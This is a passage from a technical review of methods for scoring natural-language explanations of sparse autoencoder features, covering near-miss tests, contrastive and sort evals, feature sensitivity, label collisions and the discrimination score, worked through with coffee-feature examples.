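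Precision also depends on how common near misses are in ordinary text, so a near-miss score doesn't estimate it. Suppose a feature fires on 60 texts, and the judge, using the explanation, accepts all 60, 10% of near misses, and no other texts. If the corpus contains 100 near misses, the explanation covers 10 extra texts and its precision is 0.86. If the corpus contains 2,000, the near-miss score is the same, but the explanation covers 200 extra texts and its precision is 0.23.

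A perfect score on near misses doesn't rule out a broad explanation. If a judge rejects all 50 near misses in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its acceptance rate is still 5.8%. In a corpus with 1,000 near misses, the judge could accept up to 58 of them, and precision could be as low as 0.51.

### Sentence pairs that differ in one concept

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes preliminary work on the contrastive eval, in which a language model writes the near misses. The method starts from about a hundred concepts, including photosynthesis, circular arguments and the taste of coffee. For each concept, the language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible in content, wording and structure. The researchers then look for features that fire on exactly one of the two sentences, and the judge has to identify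 that sentence.

The judge gets dataset texts that activate the feature, with the most active tokens and their activations, instead of a written explanation. The eval tests whether a feature's own examples make its behaviour predictable, so a poor result can't be due to the explainer. Evaluators could also run the eval with an explanation in place of the examples. The difference in accuracy between the two runs would give an idea of how much the explanation left out.

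Suppose a feature fires on "He enjoyed the bitter taste of the coffee" but not on "He enjoyed the bitter taste of the chocolate". A judge given the explanation "coffee" picks the right sentence. Given "bitter foods and drinks", it has to guess, because both sentences fit. Given "drinks", it picks the right sentence again, although that explanation is also too broad. A pair shows that an explanation is too broad only if the explanation fits both sentences.

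The forced choice also makes the task easier. Exactly one sentence activates the feature, so the judge only has to pick the one that fits the explanation better, whereas in detection it would have to decide whether each sentence fits well enough. The researchers discard pairs in which the feature fires on both sentences or on neither, and some of those would be failures of the explanation.

Anthropic used the eval to compare six SAE variants, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. It averaged accuracy in two ways, first counting all cases equally and then weighting each case by how strongly the feature fired. The newer variants did better than the standard design, but Anthropic warns against reading much into the small differences among them. It did not test the same features on random texts, so its results do not show how much accuracy drops when close negatives replace random ones.

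### Texts written from the explanation

The methods so far start from the feature's activations or a list of concepts. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the explanation and has a model write texts that fit it, as in generation scoring. If the explanation is too broad, many of those texts should fail to activate the feature.

He and colleagues use this both to train an explainer and to test it. They insert a feature's decoder direction into the explainer's activations, and the explainer first learns to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate explanations for each new feature. A second model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training then favours the candidate with the highest reward over a plausible one that did worse. They ran two rounds of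 this.

Rewarding only the *highest* activation does little to discourage broad explanations. For a feature that responds to "don't stop", the explanation "the word *stop*" could earn the same reward as a precise one if just one of its texts happened to contain that phrase. Averaging over the texts would lower its reward, because the texts without the phrase would count too.

For evaluation, He and colleagues report the mean activation on strongly activating texts, the mean on weakly activating texts, and the gap between the two, which they treat as a measure of specificity. The table gives the results for the first of two layers tested in Gemma 2 9B.

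| Explanations | Strongly activating texts | Weakly activating texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 19.01 | 0.62 | 18.39 |
| Neuronpedia, written by GPT-5 | 26.22 | 0.55 | 25.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 28.72 | 0.47 | 28.25 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the strongly activating texts. Across three models, two layers each and five sources of explanations, the average on the weakly activating texts was at most 3.5% of the average on the strongly activating ones. In the other Gemma 2 9B layer, Neuronpedia's explanations by Claude had a lower average on the weak texts than SAEExplainer's, 0.99 compared with 1.19, but SAEExplainer still had the larger gap. The measure therefore mainly reflects how well an explanation helps a model write activating texts, and the near-miss texts hardly affect it.

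Measuring a feature's activation on a text written from its explanation can help catch very broad explanations. Neuronpedia's explanation for one Gemma feature was about coding syntax, web development and programming instructions. A text written from it, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's explanation instead named the Dart programming language and several of its components, and the text written from it produced an activation of 135.54, above the maximum of 80.59 recorded on Neuronpedia. But that text was a single sentence mentioning almost every term in the explanation, so the high activation doesn't show which terms mattered. Testing a separate text for each term would be better.

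In another case, GPT-5 explained a Llama 3.1 8B feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text full of such verbs didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer explained the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and the text for that explanation activated it strongly.

A counterexample can also be a text that activates the feature even though the explanation excludes it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, look for both kinds of counterexample in features that seem to represent reasoning. They insert tokens associated with a feature into other text to see whether the tokens alone activate it, and use a language model to guide the search for further counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes reasoning texts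 that strongly activated a feature but suppressed it once they were altered. It concludes that such features may track simple cues that tend to accompany reasoning. If so, "reasoning" would be the wrong explanation, and narrowing it would not correct it.

### New texts that ought to activate the feature

When texts written from an explanation fail to activate a feature, the feature itself may be unreliable. Tian and colleagues check this without using the explanation. They have GPT-4.1 mini read 15 short passages that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and write ten new ones like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it.

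In early trials, Tian and colleagues also included an automatically written explanation in the prompt. The new texts then activated the feature less often, which they attribute to the explanations sometimes being too general and imprecise. This is fairly direct evidence that explanations are broader than the examples they summarise.

Their main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 fired often enough and still fired on shortened versions of their examples. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among those, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Overall, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

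Tian and colleagues also asked people to compare individual passages with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where the passages came from. The raters called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Most of the failures therefore appear to be near misses rather than bad writing by GPT-4.1 mini. Because readers could not tell these near misses from real activating passages, an explanation in ordinary language would have little chance of excluding them.

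A feature's sensitivity roughly limits how precise its explanation can be. If the sensitivity is 0.5, an explanation that covers exactly the kind of text in the feature's examples would have a precision of about 0.5 on such texts. Precision well below this limit suggests that the explanation is too broad.

The share of unreliable features may be higher than 6%, because the filtering removes rare and complicated features. In the largest SAEs, it removed 79% of the sample. Average sensitivity fell as dictionary size grew in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared.

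Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause by studying SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features on each token. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the features that fired on the original still fired. As the number of features grew from 3,072 to 12,288 and *k* also increased, sensitivity fell more for rare features (from 0.650 to 0.585) than for common ones (from 0.998 to 0.956).

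They then varied the two settings separately. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the dictionary size made a difference of only about 0.02. This is somewhat at odds with the decline that Tian and colleagues found in larger SAEs. But the GPT-2 experiment used much smaller dictionaries and tested paraphrases instead of new texts, so both results may be correct.

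Suppose *k* is 2 and three features score 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. The third feature does not fire, but a paraphrase that raises its score by 0.02 would make it fire instead of the second. With 12,288 features and *k* at 128, the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 for 54% of the texts. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

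Whether such a feature fires depends partly on its competitors, so a near miss may not differ in meaning from an activating text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained the SAE to keep features that fire on a text ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of it, which raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points. They caution that some features represent particular wording. Those features should stop firing when a paraphrase changes that wording.

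### When the gap is in the feature

These results are relevant to the main objection to near-miss tests, which is that absorption can lower the score of a sensible explanation. The coffee feature does not activate on texts about espresso, so those texts lower the score of the explanation "coffee".

Choosing near misses by decoder direction may make this worse. The general and specific features in the simulation by Chanin and colleagues would be neighbours, so the test's negatives would come from the gap in the general feature's activations. But their "short" feature in Gemma pointed only slightly in the direction of "starts with S", so it's unclear how often neighbour-based tests have this problem.

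We could accept the penalty. Someone who uses the feature to detect mentions of coffee will miss espresso, and the score should reflect that. This reply works well if the explanation is meant to predict when the feature fires, but less well if it is meant to describe what the feature contributes to the network, which "coffee, except espresso" would misrepresent.

Comparing the explanation with the feature's sensitivity is more informative. Suppose a feature activates on 85% of texts modelled on its own examples, 80% of texts written from the explanation "coffee", and 30% of texts written from "hot drinks". The feature's unreliability would account for most of the failures with "coffee" but few of those with "hot drinks". Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, so their test should in principle detect it.

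It could miss the espresso gap, though, because a feature that never fires on espresso has no espresso texts among its examples, and a model imitating those examples may not write any. Sensitivity would then look high, and an evaluator would attribute every failure on espresso to the explanation. The espresso texts would have to come from somewhere else, such as a similarity search or a neighbouring feature.

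Discarding near misses on which a more specific feature fires would protect "coffee", but it would also protect explanations that really are too broad. In the example of the eleven San Francisco features, nearly all the near misses for any one feature are texts on which one of the other ten fires. Discarding those texts would remove the evidence of splitting along with the effects of absorption.

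Anthropic gives the example of a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not on another. It concludes that either the feature does not precisely capture a concept or the interpretation is not precise enough. A near-miss failure by itself does not show which is the case.

### Other features that fit the same explanation

Passing a near-miss test is evidence that an explanation excludes certain texts on which its feature does not fire, but much weaker evidence that it excludes other features. Suppose feature A fires on 100 texts about coffee in cafés, and feature B fires on 98 of the same texts and two others. An explanation that covers exactly A's texts excludes every near miss, and its precision and recall are both 1.0 for A and both 0.98 for B.

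The near-miss test for A includes few texts that activate B. Delisle and Tan use only texts that do not activate the explained feature, which excludes the 98 texts that activate both A and B and leaves only two that activate B but not A. Excluding the shared texts is right for measuring precision, since they are not errors, but those texts would also show how well the explanation fits B.

The test also covers only ten neighbours out of 131,000 features, and it can miss features that fire on similar texts but have different decoder directions. McCann's "plural nouns" features were spread over different models and layers, so many of them would never appear as neighbours in the same SAE. To find out whether an explanation also fits feature B, evaluators have to score it against the texts on which B fires.

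## Can an explanation pick out its feature from similar ones?

Researchers have rarely tested directly whether an explanation can pick out its feature from similar ones. The main evidence comes from labels written by human experts, an experiment on five coffee features in one SAE, and side-by-side comparisons of features by three experts. In each case, some explanations failed to distinguish a feature from similar ones, but it is much less clear how common such explanations are.

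### Labels that many features share

McCann reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled for the Sparse Feature Circuits project. The features come from SAEs for two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 593 features (82.1%) share their label with at least one other feature.

McCann calls this descriptive collision. If *E*(*f*) is the explanation of feature *f*, the collision cluster of *f* is the set of all features with the same explanation, including *f* itself:

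$$C_E(f) = \{\,g : E(g) = E(f)\,\}$$

To measure how far a label narrows down the choice of feature, McCann uses mutual information. Suppose someone picks one of *N* features at random and reveals only its label. If *n*<sub>a</sub> features have label *a*, the label supplies this many bits of information about which feature it was:

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the uncertainty before reading the label, and the sum is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, if two of four features share a label and the other two each have their own, the label provides 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits of information.

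For the 722 features, the maximum is 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, so 2.85 bits are lost. "Plural nouns", the label on 101 features, accounts for 0.93 bits of that loss. With only 235 labels, at least 1.62 bits would have been lost even if the experts had used every label equally often, because the labels would then have supplied 7.88 bits. The other 1.23 bits were lost because the experts used some labels more often than others.

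McCann also claims that ignoring collision inflates reported interpretability by about a third of the bits needed to identify a feature. That doesn't follow, because the usual scores aren't measured in bits and McCann didn't score any of the labels.

The reported mean cluster size of 3.07 is an average over labels (722 features divided by 235 labels), so "plural nouns" counts once, as does each of the 129 labels that occur on a single feature. Someone who starts from a feature needs the average over features instead, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by 722. The fifteen largest clusters contribute 20.2 to this average, and McCann's other counts imply a total between 21.5 and 22.1. A randomly chosen feature therefore shares its label with about 21 others on average. "Plural nouns" contributes 14 of the 22, so this average depends heavily on one label.

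The number of features is also slightly uncertain. McCann starts from 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features and removes one duplicate, which should leave 746, not 722. The missing 24 make little difference, because even if all 24 had unique labels, the proportion of features with a shared label would still be 79.5%.

A more serious problem is which features the experts labelled. The fifteen most common labels all concern nouns, noun phrases, subjects, verbs or pronouns, so the labelled features are clearly not a random sample of what a language model represents. The labels supply 80.9% of the maximum for Pythia but only 61.8% for Gemma. McCann attributes the difference largely to more of the Gemma features coming from the same conceptual region. A random sample of features would probably have a collision rate below 82.1%, at least until it became large enough to include many related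 features.

### Collisions within and across layers

Some collisions would disappear if the label also included the feature's model, layer and component. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 apply to features in at least two layers. "Plural nouns" appears in both models and in four kinds of component: the residual stream, the feed-forward network, the attention output and the token embedding.

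The table lists some of the largest clusters. A site is one component in one layer. McCann writes that "plural nouns" covers 18 layers, but the table with the same figure gives it as the number of sites, so the number of layers may be lower.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural subjects | 18 | 5 |
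| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

Naming the site would not distinguish the ten "she" features, which all come from the same one. It also could not separate all 101 "plural nouns" features, because there are only 18 sites. At most 17 of the 101 could be alone at their site, so at least 84 share one with another "plural nouns" feature. If each site has one SAE, the same reasoning across the fifteen largest clusters shows that at least 239 features, a third of the corpus, share an SAE with another feature from their cluster.

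McCann's count of exactly matching labels overstates the problem by ignoring the notes that experts added to some labels. These notes distinguish "plural nouns" features that fire in algebra from others that fire in scientific writing or in several languages, but only 70 features have one. The count also understates the problem, because it treats "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three separate labels. Together they cover 41 features, and a reader would struggle to say how the labels differ.

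McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human ones, but did not test any. This seems doubtful if a collision means two identical strings, because the human labels average three words, and an explainer that writes full sentences will rarely produce the same one twice. Two differently worded sentences can still describe the same texts, so a low count of identical strings would be weak evidence that the explanations tell features apart.

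### What the invariance proposition proves

McCann argues that standard scores cannot detect collision and supports this with a proposition. Let *T* be a set of evaluation texts and *S* any score that depends only on the explanation and on which texts in *T* activate the feature. If features *f* and *g* fire on exactly the same texts in *T* and have the same explanation, then

$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T)$$

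The proof takes one line, because every input to *S* is the same for both features. McCann calls the proposition trivial in form and acknowledges that its assumption is strong. The proposition does not apply to features A and B from the coffee example, which fire on 60 and 50 of 100 coffee texts but fire together on only 30.

The closest real case is probably duplication within one dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes SAEs in which several features encode the same or similar concepts and notes that such duplicates tend to activate together. If two features fire on all the same texts, no description of those texts could separate them. McCann's remedy, described below, couldn't either, because it needs texts on which only one of them fires.

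McCann therefore relies on an approximate version, in which features with the same label fire on correlated texts and so get similar scores. But features can get similar scores without firing on similar texts. In detection, "coffee" scores almost the same for A and B, although on half of the coffee texts one fires and the other doesn't. McCann is right that a high score doesn't identify a feature, but the proposition adds little support for this.

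McCann also predicts that explainers selected for high scores will produce generic explanations. In the coffee example, the correct explanation of A, "coffee bought in a café", scores 0.2 percentage points higher than "coffee". But if the specific explanation missed one of A's 60 texts, its accuracy would fall to 99.2%, below the 99.8% for "coffee". Selection would then favour the generic explanation, as McCann predicts, because missing a text that activates the feature lowers accuracy far more than covering one that doesn't.

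### The discrimination score

As a remedy, McCann proposes testing each explanation against particular neighbours. The method first finds the *k* features whose firing overlaps most with that of *f*, as measured by the Jaccard index. For each neighbour *g*, it draws pairs of texts. In each pair, *f* fires on *t*⁺ but *g* does not, and *g* fires on *t*⁻ but *f* does not. The judge reads the explanation of *f* and gives the probability *J* that the feature fires on each text. The discrimination score is the proportion of pairs in which *t*⁺ gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours:

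$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

In the coffee example, A fires without B on 30 texts, and B fires without A on 20. The table shows the scores of four possible explanations of A against B. The judge gives a probability of 1 to texts the explanation covers and 0 to all others.

| Explanation of A | A-only texts covered | B-only texts covered | Score as defined | Score if ties count half |
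|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee bought in a café | 30 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| coffee and cake in a café | 18 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| coffee | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| coffee drunk in the morning | 0 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

McCann says that an explanation true of both features should score about 0.5. Under the formula as written, "coffee" scores 0, because the judge gives both texts the same probability and a tie doesn't count as a success. An uninformative explanation therefore gets the same score as one that describes the wrong feature. Counting each tie as half a success, as AUROC does, gives the intended 0.5. A judge with finely graded probabilities would produce few exact ties, so "coffee" would probably score close to 0.5 even without this correction. But with a judge that rounds its probabilities, "coffee" could score anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so uncorrected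 scores from different judges would not be comparable.

If ties count as half and the judge answers yes or no, the discrimination score equals balanced accuracy, ½ + ½(*R* − *F*), where *R* is the share of A-only texts that the explanation covers and *F* is the share of B-only texts that it covers. The score is therefore a detection test in which the negatives are texts that activate a chosen neighbour and the positives exclude any text that activates both features.

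Delisle and Tan's near-miss test has almost the same design, except that it keeps the shared texts among the positives and chooses neighbours by decoder direction. Machine-written explanations of random features averaged about 0.68 on this test. McCann did not compute the discrimination score for any explanation, so this average is the closest result to a large-scale measurement of that score.

The score can't replace a measure of precision. The explanation "anything except coffee drunk in the morning" covers all 30 A-only texts and none of the 20 B-only texts, so it scores 1.0 against B. But it covers 9,950 of the 10,000 texts in the corpus, and A fires on only 30 of those. McCann recommends using the score alongside detection and the other standard scores. Detection with random negatives would be especially useful here because it would show that this explanation is too broad.

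### Which neighbours to test against

The score cannot be computed for a pair of features when one fires only where the other does. Suppose a third feature, C, fires on 25 of A's 60 texts and nowhere else. C never fires without A, so neither feature's explanation can be tested against the other feature. This could affect many pairs. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang studied, one feature fired mostly where the other did in 15.3% of pairs with similar decoder directions.

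A small change would fix the test for C's explanation. Evaluators could take *t*⁺ from any text on which C fires and *t*⁻ from texts on which A fires alone. "Coffee" would then score 0.5 for C, as it should. No such change would fix the test for A's explanation, because A fires on every text on which C fires.

Choosing neighbours by the Jaccard index can miss features that share a topic, because they may never fire together. The eleven San Francisco features from the earlier example fire on separate texts, so their Jaccard index with one another is zero. The eight nearest neighbours of any one of them might instead respond to California, bridges or street names. The explanation "San Francisco" could score close to 1 against all eight, although it describes the other ten San Francisco features just as well. The Jaccard index would also miss the two determiner features, which hardly ever fire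 together, but a search by decoder direction would find them.

McCann acknowledges that the choice of neighbours will change the scores but conjectures that it won't much change how explanations rank. This conjecture is untested, and the San Francisco example suggests that the ranking could change a lot. For testing whether a label belongs to only one feature, the obvious neighbours are features with the same or a very similar label, regardless of how they fire.

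Averaging over neighbours can also hide a complete failure on one of them. If an explanation separates its feature perfectly from seven neighbours and not at all from the eighth, its average score is (7 + 0.5)/8, or 0.94. Evaluators should therefore report the lowest score for any neighbour as well as the average.

McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. That estimate seems too high, because the 32 pairs contain 64 texts, while the detection test that Paulo and colleagues ran used 200 passages per explanation. The main drawback of so few pairs is that the score is noisy. With 32 independent pairs, a score of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15.

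### Dividing by the size of the cluster

McCann also offers a cheaper correction that needs no further work from a judge. It divides the detection score by the number of features with the same explanation:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(f) = \frac{S_{\text{det}}(f)}{|C_E(f)|}$$

A "plural nouns" explanation with a detection score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009. This penalty is much too harsh, even for smaller clusters. If features A and B share the explanation "coffee", A's score falls from 0.998 to 0.499. A nonsensical explanation that no other feature has would keep its chance score of 0.5 and so score higher than A's. Subtracting the chance level before dividing would at least prevent this.

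The penalty has other faults that are harder to repair. It depends on how many features someone has labelled, so an explanation's score falls whenever a new feature receives the same label, even if the new label is a mistake. The penalty is also the same whether two features with the same label fire on the same texts or have nothing else in common. An explainer could avoid it by writing "nouns in the plural" for one feature and "plural nouns" for another. Cluster size is therefore a poor multiplier, but it is still worth reporting as a warning because counting identical labels takes almost no computation.

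### The sort eval

In August 2024, Anthropic described the sort eval, a test that compares two features directly. The researchers wanted to check whether a feature's strongest examples can be used to predict its other examples. They also wanted to know whether the meanings of closely related features could be told apart, since SAEs contain clusters of such features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts.

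As in the contrastive eval, the judge works from examples. It receives the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, plus one more text, and picks the feature more likely to activate on that text. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The meaning of the result depends on how the pairs are chosen. If feature A is paired with one that responds to legal clauses, the judge only has to notice that A's examples are about coffee. High accuracy on random pairs therefore shows that a feature's examples have something recognisable in common, but not that the feature differs from similar ones. Anthropic's standard SAE had about 260,000 features, so a feature with ten close matches would be paired with one of them in only about one random pair in 26,000.

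If A is paired with B, the judge has to notice that one set of examples is about cafés and the other about mornings. A judge that notices only that both are about coffee would be right half the time. For a single feature, the gap between the judge's accuracy on random pairs and on similar pairs would therefore show how much of the feature's apparent clarity comes from what it shares with similar features.

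When two features are similar, both may fire on the same text. Half of the texts that activate A also activate B, so if evaluators drew texts at random from those that activate A, even a judge that understood both features perfectly would have to guess on half of them, and its expected accuracy would be 75%. Evaluators could avoid this by using only texts that activate just one of the two features, as McCann does, or by asking which feature fires more strongly relative to its own maximum.

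Anthropic used random pairs of features to compare SAE designs. It chose its metrics by how well they tracked the SAE's evaluation loss, the sum of its reconstruction and sparsity losses, as it varied the number of features and the amount of training. This is a reasonable way to find a general measure of quality, but it may disfavor a test that uses similar pairs. A larger dictionary usually has a lower loss, but it also splits concepts more finely, so each feature has more similar neighbors and the test gets harder.

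The sort eval also doesn't test written explanations, and working from examples probably gives the judge an advantage. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra predicted which of two images more strongly activated an SAE feature of an image model. In every setting, it did better with the feature's top images than with a text explanation, even though it had written the explanation from those images. As with the contrastive eval, evaluators could repeat the sort eval with explanations in place of examples. If accuracy on similar pairs then fell close to 50%, the explanations would be missing a difference that the examples show.

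### Five coffee features in one SAE

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested descriptions that the language model o4-mini had written for related features from a single SAE. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. In layer 18, they found five features whose descriptions mention coffee.

For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its description better than the other features' descriptions. The list for "references to cafés and coffee culture" included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar", and the list for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew". They measured how strongly each feature activated on all the terms, rescaled the activations to make the features comparable, and added them up for each list. If the descriptions distinguished the features,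 each list would activate its own feature most, so the highest value in every column of the table would be on the diagonal.

| Feature | Drinks terms | General coffee terms | Experience terms | Café terms | Cultural terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
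| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Only the general terms and the café terms activated their own feature most. With five features, random matching would get one list right on average and two or more right about a quarter of the time. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are unsuitable for telling the features apart. The café description may be an exception, but the results as a whole are hardly better than chance.

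The test probably made the descriptions look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers presented the terms without context and the drinks feature depends on context. It fires after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone, so it had little chance of responding to "Pinot Noir" on its own. Its description is still misleading, because a reader would not expect the feature to fire on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee". The sample was also small, with five features and 50 terms that the researchers picked themselves.

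Other examples from the same study suggest that descriptions can leave out real differences between features. In layer 27, one feature is described as "sentences that discuss coffee experiences and related cultural practices" and another as "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Both fired on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only the first also fired on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". A third feature in that layer, described as "words related to coffee", fired on only two of the coffee terms tested, "frappuccino" and "arabica".

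Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across all 32 layers with descriptions that mention coffee. Most of these descriptions differ slightly, so counting identical descriptions would miss much of the overlap. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the exact description "references to coffee", but they fired differently on the same text and had different effects when the researchers used them to steer the model. The one in layer 29 fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The three descriptions match partly because this feature's description is wrong, and describing the token instead would have distinguished it from the other two.

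### Swapping explanations between features

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for feature descriptions. A description has weak support if it fits only selected activating examples, and moderate support if it predicts when the feature fires on unseen texts. Stronger support requires hard negatives, counterexamples and evidence that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

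Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scored features with other features' explanations. This control checked whether judges rely on explanations at all, which is a different question from whether an explanation can pick out its feature from similar ones. Stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small gave Chen reason to doubt that judges do. The passages were nearly always cropped so that the most active token was in the middle, and a rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges. Because this rule ignores the explanation, it would give every explanation of a feature the same score. However, Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and the judges rarely followed the rule in the few passages where it gave the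 wrong answer.

Chen then ran simulation scoring on ordinary passages cut at random positions, which removes this cue. Each feature's own explanation was compared with one shuffled in from another feature. The scores are correlations between real and predicted activations.

| Features | Judge | Own explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 SAE features, GPT-2 small | Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.331 | 0.013 |
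| 49 SAE features, GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |

For the neurons, Chen used OpenAI's original mix of top-activating and random texts. In all three comparisons, shuffling removed at least 90% of the score. The judges were clearly using the explanations, which contained information about their own features that randomly chosen explanations lacked.

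But a shuffled explanation usually comes from an unrelated feature, so the control has the same limitation as the sort eval on random pairs. The next table shows this limitation in the detection scores of feature A. In one column, A and B have precise explanations that cover exactly the texts on which each fires. In the other, both have the explanation "coffee".

| Explanation used to score A | Precise explanations | "Coffee" for both |
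|---|---|---|
| A's own | 100% | 99.8% |
| B's | 74.9% | 99.8% |
| An unrelated feature's | 50% | 50% |

Swapping in B's explanation shows whether A's explanation is precise or shared, because the score falls by a quarter if the explanations are precise and not at all if they are the same. Swapping in an unrelated explanation doesn't show this, because the score falls to chance in both columns. The swap with B's explanation would be easy to add to an existing detection test, since evaluators already have that explanation and can reuse the same passages. However, it could not tell the two cases apart if A and B fired on the same texts, because even precise explanations would then be interchangeable.

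Small differences between neighbours may also be hard to measure with current judges. Chen scored 105 explanations of the 49 SAE features, two to four per feature, on about ten ordinary passages each. When Chen split the test passages in half, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves for a quarter to a third of the features. A judge that can't reliably rank several explanations of one feature will need many more passages to distinguish two neighbours with similar explanations.

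### Reading two features side by side

Kim and colleagues had three interpretability experts compare pairs of features from a Gemma 2 9B SAE that had 16,384 features and machine-written explanations. Those features form about 134 million pairs, so their tool selected pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. The experts read activating texts for both features side by side. Each expert labelled 59 to 79 pairs, at about 30 to 50 seconds per pair, and a classifier extended their judgments to the remaining pairs.

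In one pair, the first feature fired on "station", "static", "Stanford" and other words that begin with "sta", but apparently not on "state", and the second fired only on "state". Each explanation was faithful to its feature, but an expert noticed the odd boundary only by comparing the two.

The discrimination score would show a problem with only one of the two explanations here. If the explanation of the broader feature is "words that begin with *sta*", it also covers "state", so the judge can't separate the two features and the score is 0.5 with ties counted as half. The narrower feature's explanation, "references to *state*", excludes "station" and "static", so it scores 1.0. An evaluator has to test both explanations to see that they overlap even though the features don't fire together. Selecting pairs by Jaccard index would probably miss this pair, because the two features fire on different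 words.

After the classifier had extended the experts' judgments, their totals for features in such arbitrarily divided pairs were 57, 18 and 42, or at most 0.35% of the SAE's features. These totals are probably too low. When Kim and colleagues later compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model, each expert's results included only 23% to 44% of the set's arbitrary splits. The totals are also narrower than a count of collisions, because they leave out pairs that divide a concept sensibly but have explanations too vague to show how the two features differ, such as one feature for coffee in cafés and another for coffee in the morning.

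## Is the explanation at fault, or the feature?

An explanation with a low score may describe a clean feature badly, or it may describe a mixed feature about as well as a short phrase can. A better explainer would help only in the first case. A single score rarely shows which case applies, but a combination of scores sometimes does.

### Four scores for one explanation

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each explanation in four ways. *Clarity* measures how well a language model can use the explanation to write texts that activate the feature. It compares the feature's activation on a written text, *a*<sub>c</sub>, with its activation on a random text from a corpus, *a*<sub>n</sub>:

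$$G = \left|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

This is AUROC rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The formula counts ties as failures, so a feature that was inactive on every text would get a probability of 0 and a perfect *G* of 1. For SAE features, which are usually inactive, ties should count as half.

*Responsiveness* is the same quantity for natural texts. Puri and colleagues sample texts from the top of the feature's activation range and from lower down, and a judge decides whether each one expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. They discard the partial cases and compare the feature's activations on the other two groups. Discarding the partial cases seems wise, because their usual judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of them.

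*Purity* uses the same ratings to measure whether the strongest activations all belong to the concept. It is the average precision over all activation thresholds *j*:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and *r*<sub>j</sub> is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. Low purity means the feature fires strongly on texts the explanation doesn't cover, so the explanation has poor recall.

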